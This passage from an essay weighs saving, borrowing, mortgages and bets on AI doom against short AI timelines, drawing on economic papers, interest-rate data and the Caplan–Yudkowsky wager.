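*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) is more useful for deciding what to hold than how much to save. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper. In its main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI stocks also more than triple, while dividends on other stocks rise by only 20%, so AI stocks pay off when wages fall.

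Investors who anticipate this bid up the price of AI stocks. If the chance of such a leap is 1% a year and there is no risk of extinction, AI stocks cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other stocks cost 13.3 times theirs. A dollar in AI stocks therefore earns half the dividends of a dollar in other stocks before the leap, and only about a third more than a dollar in other stocks afterwards. If a fifth of leaps end in extinction, AI stocks lose some of their premium because the insurance they provide doesn't help investors who die.

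Even then, the protection is partial, because ordinary investors can't buy the privately held stakes that gain most. Government transfers could do far more. In an example where output grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves, a 30% tax on the owners of AI would leave the household with 3.5 times what it had before, even if 27% of the proceeds were wasted. A saver can't arrange such a transfer alone, and p depends in large part on whether a government would make one.

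### The permanent underclass

The fear that people who aren't rich before AI arrives never will be has become a meme in Silicon Valley. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gave it an economic basis. In the past, accumulating capital has reduced the return on it, because extra hammers are worth less when there aren't enough workers to use them. Robots could do that work. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make inequality grow without limit, until the heirs of today's most patient AI investors own most of everything. The blogger Scott Alexander sets out a related argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*: if AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate and the gaps between them never close.

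Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) makes fun of the worry. He thinks a few oligarchs would capture everything only in "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance. Even then, he writes, people would be fine, because Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and a tenth of several galaxies would buy everyone a moon. Some readers asked what would happen if Amodei broke the pledge or somebody else won.

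Alexander is probably right that a permanent underclass needs an unusual combination of events: human labour becomes worthless, the law goes on protecting property, and voters fail to obtain even a small share of a vast income. Fear of that outcome would be a poor reason for a well-paid engineer to spend their thirties pursuing a second million. But he was writing for people who are already well off, and his joke doesn't help someone who loses their job to AI two or three years before any government pays them an income. People in countries with no large AI companies to tax might have to wait longer. Metaculus forecasters expect 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, and a household that spends $4,000 a month would need $112,000 to get through that period without wages. Preparing for a loss of wages is a much better reason to save than hoping for a share of the galaxies, and the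 money has to be accessible when the wages stop.

### When an employer adds to the savings

An employer match can make contributing to a retirement account worthwhile even for someone who expects to withdraw the money early. With a 50% match, a $1,000 contribution becomes $1,500. The 10% early-withdrawal penalty reduces that to $1,350 before income tax, compared with $1,000 if the worker takes the money as pay.

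The employer match can be worth taking even for a worker who is quite pessimistic. If we ignore growth and risk aversion, the worker comes out ahead on average as long as they have at least a 74% chance of being alive to collect. A 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly, is about 7% a year. At that rate, the worker comes out ahead on average if they can withdraw the money within about four years.

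Access is often the harder condition to meet, because many plans let current employees withdraw money only for particular reasons, such as hardship. A worker who leaves before they own the employer's match gets back only $900 of the $1,000 they contributed, and would have been better off taking the money as pay.

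## Whether to borrow

People who expect AI to kill everyone soon are often asked why, if they believe this, they haven't borrowed all they can. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He thinks they "obviously would" if they took their own view seriously.

Short AI timelines can give people an economic reason to borrow. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave the example of someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as this year. If this person borrows $10 at no interest, they will repay $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to collect the debt. They should want to borrow at least a little at any real interest rate below 100%. Someone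 who expects AI to make them rich also has a reason to borrow, because the money is more useful to them now and repaying it will be easy later.

But the example justifies much less borrowing than Caplan has in mind. Suppose the person has no savings and can borrow at 8%. Under the same assumptions about risk aversion as in the two-period saving model, they should borrow about 28% of a year's income if γ is 1 and about 10% if γ is 3. Each extra dollar borrowed adds less enjoyment this year than the one before and, if the person survives, makes next year harder. These amounts assume a 50% chance of extinction within a year, which is far more pessimistic than Soares is.

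### Whether financial markets expect transformative AI

If enough people reasoned this way, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. Chow and colleagues use a standard equation for this:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected economic growth, and ρ is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. σ is how much people care about keeping their consumption steady over time, and plays the same role as γ. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the real interest rate would rise from 3% to 31% if expected growth rose from 2% to 30%.

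The actual US rate on 30-year inflation-linked bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In a fuller version of the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points to 30-year rates, and a 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years. They suggested that anyone who thought the market was wrong, and loans therefore too cheap, should consider borrowing, perhaps to pay for AI safety work.

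Rates have risen since then. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, put the 30-year real rate at about 3% in August, near an 18-year high. If AI expectations explained the whole 1.4-point increase, the 2023 model would imply a slightly over 20% chance of transformative AI within two decades. They probably explain much less. Investors told Robertson that a leading cause was the large supply of bonds from AI companies and governments, which pushes up rates even if nobody expects transformative AI. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had already borrowed twice as much as in all of 2025.

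Ordinary yields, which include expected inflation, have followed a similar pattern. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that the 10-year Treasury yield reached 5.34% around the start of October, its highest since 2002, and that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI. The 10-year yield was 5.09% on 3 December, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Mostly Hold Steady* (2026).

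It is also unclear whether expecting AGI should raise interest rates. In Maresca's 2025 model, they rose to 10–16%. In a newer model of his, the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero while economic growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. The extra return on shares grows from 6% to over 20%. Roughly, the gains go to households that own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend, so they accept a lower return.

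Some evidence fits the newer model better. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at US bond yields before and after 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect AGI sooner. Under the simple 2023 equation, that news should have raised yields. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell why yields fell. One possible explanation is that investors came to think an extreme outcome, good or bad, was less likely.

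So a 3% real rate is only weak evidence against short timelines. Someone with good reasons to expect AGI by 2030 needn't change their mind because bond traders seem calm. But Maresca's newer model also weakens the case for borrowing. If AI enriches shareholders and leaves other households with less to spend, a household with debts and no shares will find it harder to repay them.

### Repaying a loan before the catastrophe

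Anyone with savings they can reach should spend those before borrowing. A person who has $50,000 earning 5% and borrows another $50,000 at 8% ends the first year about $1,500 worse off than if they had spent the savings. Retirement money can be an exception, because the early-withdrawal penalty may cost more than the loan. So the people with the best reason to borrow are mostly those with nothing else to spend, and a mistake would also hurt them most.

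Mowshowitz questions whether borrowing money due back in 2033 gives a person more to spend. If they intend to repay it if the world still exists, they have to start preparing now, so they haven't gained much. He applies this even to someone who is sure that AGI will come by 2050 and almost sure that it will kill everyone. That person still sees a large chance that AGI will arrive after the loan is due, and they could run short of money just before it matters most.

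Most loans are worse than the one in his example because repayment starts immediately. A $50,000 loan over ten years at 8% costs about $7,450 a year. After 6.7 years the borrower has paid back the $50,000 they received, so they come out ahead in cash only if the end comes sooner. If it comes after three years, they are $27,600 ahead. If it doesn't come within the ten years, they pay $24,500 in interest.

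With inflation at 2.5%, the loan's real interest rate is about 5.4%. A borrower who cares only about the average outcome, and values a dollar equally in every year, breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is about 5% a year, or 41% over the decade. Soares's odds of catastrophe are higher, so a small loan could make sense for him on this narrow test. The break-even chance is higher if most of the danger comes late in the decade, after the borrower has made most of the payments, and for anyone who is risk-averse and borrows a lot.

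Debt is most dangerous if people lose their jobs to AI before anyone pays them an income to replace their wages, which is also the future that gives them the best reason to save. Over 28 months without wages, the payments on this loan would add about $17,400 to a household's living costs.

Some borrowers may hope to profit when other people come to share their short timelines and interest rates jump. Mowshowitz doubts that the market would adjust in time. One household's borrowing has no effect on world interest rates, and tens of millions of people might have to change their saving before rates moved much. Even if rates did jump, the gain would go to borrowers who still had the money to invest at the new rates. Someone who had spent it on a trip would just have a loan at a rate below the new ones. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden catastrophe would ruin a bet on rising rates.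 They point out that it wouldn't ruin a plan to borrow and spend, which doesn't depend on rates rising.

That plan still needs a lender. Banks want to see income or security, which limits how much people can borrow, and people who already have assets get the best terms. In an online discussion of bets on AI doom, one participant said they could only get loans secured by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%.

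### Why a mortgage is different

Mowshowitz's short answer on whether to take on a lot of debt is "No, except for a mortgage." A mortgage lets an ordinary person borrow a large sum for a long time, often with tax advantages. In the US, the rate is usually fixed for 30 years. The average rate was 7.21% in early December 2026, up from 6.19% a year earlier (The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026)). At that rate, payments on a $50,000 loan are about $4,100 a year, and after 12.2 years they add up to more than the amount borrowed.

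| When the end comes | Net cash, 10-year loan at 8% | Net cash, 30-year mortgage at 7.21% |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | +$27,600 | +$37,700 |
| After 5 years | +$12,700 | +$29,400 |
| After 10 years | −$24,500 | +$8,900 |
| After 15 years | −$24,500 | −$11,700 |
| Not within 30 years | −$24,500 | −$73,400 |

The mortgage is not as bad as it looks in the last row, because the borrower has had a house to live in for 30 years and still owns it. They would have had to pay for housing anyway, so being wrong about AI costs them far less than it would have if they had spent the money on holidays.

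A borrower with a fixed rate also doesn't have to decide which economists are right. If AI drives rates up, the payment stays the same, and if it drives them down, as in Maresca's newer model, American borrowers who still have an income can usually refinance at the lower rate for a fee. One writer on AI locked in a 30-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021 and later said it had made them more money than all their other income since. AI was only a small part of the writer's motive, and lenders no longer offer that rate.

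The exemption for mortgages is narrow because the money goes into the house. A mortgage can pay for a bucket list only indirectly, for example if a buyer who could put down 40% puts down 20% and keeps the rest in cash. Mowshowitz also warns that a house ties up capital and ties its owner to one place, a drawback for someone who may want to move quickly. He recommended mortgages partly because their interest rates were low, and that argument is weaker at 7.21%.

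### If the world goes on and the borrower can't pay

In the US, missed payments generally stay on a person's credit record for seven years and a bankruptcy for up to ten. Both make later loans more expensive and can make it harder to rent a home. A lender who wins in court can often take up to a quarter of the borrower's take-home pay. Bankruptcy can cancel most credit-card debt and personal loans, but the borrower may have to give up savings and property that the law doesn't protect. Student loans are much harder to cancel, and a mortgage lender can still take the house.

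Bankruptcy is also a poor backup for someone who never meant to repay. A court can refuse to cancel a debt if the lender proves that the borrower obtained the money by fraud, and courts are especially suspicious of luxuries bought on credit shortly before filing. If the borrower had written a forum post saying that loans are free money because the world is ending, the lender could use it as evidence.

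Borrowing because of a high P(doom) isn't necessarily unfair to the lender. If everyone dies, the lender loses nothing from the missed payments, and if AI makes everyone rich, the borrower can repay easily. The loan is unfair to the lender in futures where the lender survives and the borrower has no money. Borrowers treat the lender fairly if they intend to repay and could do so on an ordinary salary, even if they privately think they will be dead by 2032. But if they could repay only if AI made them rich, they are making the lender share a risk it never agreed to. Lenders pass such losses on to other borrowers through higher interest rates.

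### Borrowing from someone who expects to survive

It is fairer to borrow from someone who knows about the forecast and thinks it is wrong. In January 2017, Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Soares now runs. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world has survived if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

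Doubling in just under 13 years amounts to a real interest rate of 5.5% a year. Caplan calculated the same figure and called the deal mainly a bet that real rates would stay below it. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends either. The main difference is that Yudkowsky pays nothing until 2030, so he would keep the whole $100 even if the world ended in December 2029. At 2.5% inflation, the ten-year bank loan has about the same real rate, but after seven years its borrower would have paid back more than the amount borrowed.

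The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. He said he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan to bet on the world surviving. He also said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds.

In 2026, Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI, accepted $250 from Caplan and agreed to repay $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the same date. The bet runs for less than four years, so the real interest rate is at least 19% a year. In both bets the borrower breaks even on average if there is a 50% chance of doom by 2030. Because Colbourn's bet is so much shorter than Yudkowsky's, which ran for 13 years, the risk has to be at least 16% a year for him to break even. Colbourn had also made an earlier €10,000 bet that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. The other party paid that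 money to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports.

These deals are small partly because the lender has to trust the borrower. Readers of the 2017 post pointed out that Caplan was relying on Yudkowsky to remember the bet and be able to pay. It is easy to risk $100 on that, but someone who wanted to borrow $50,000 on the same terms and spend it would have to find a lender willing to wait years for repayment without collateral.
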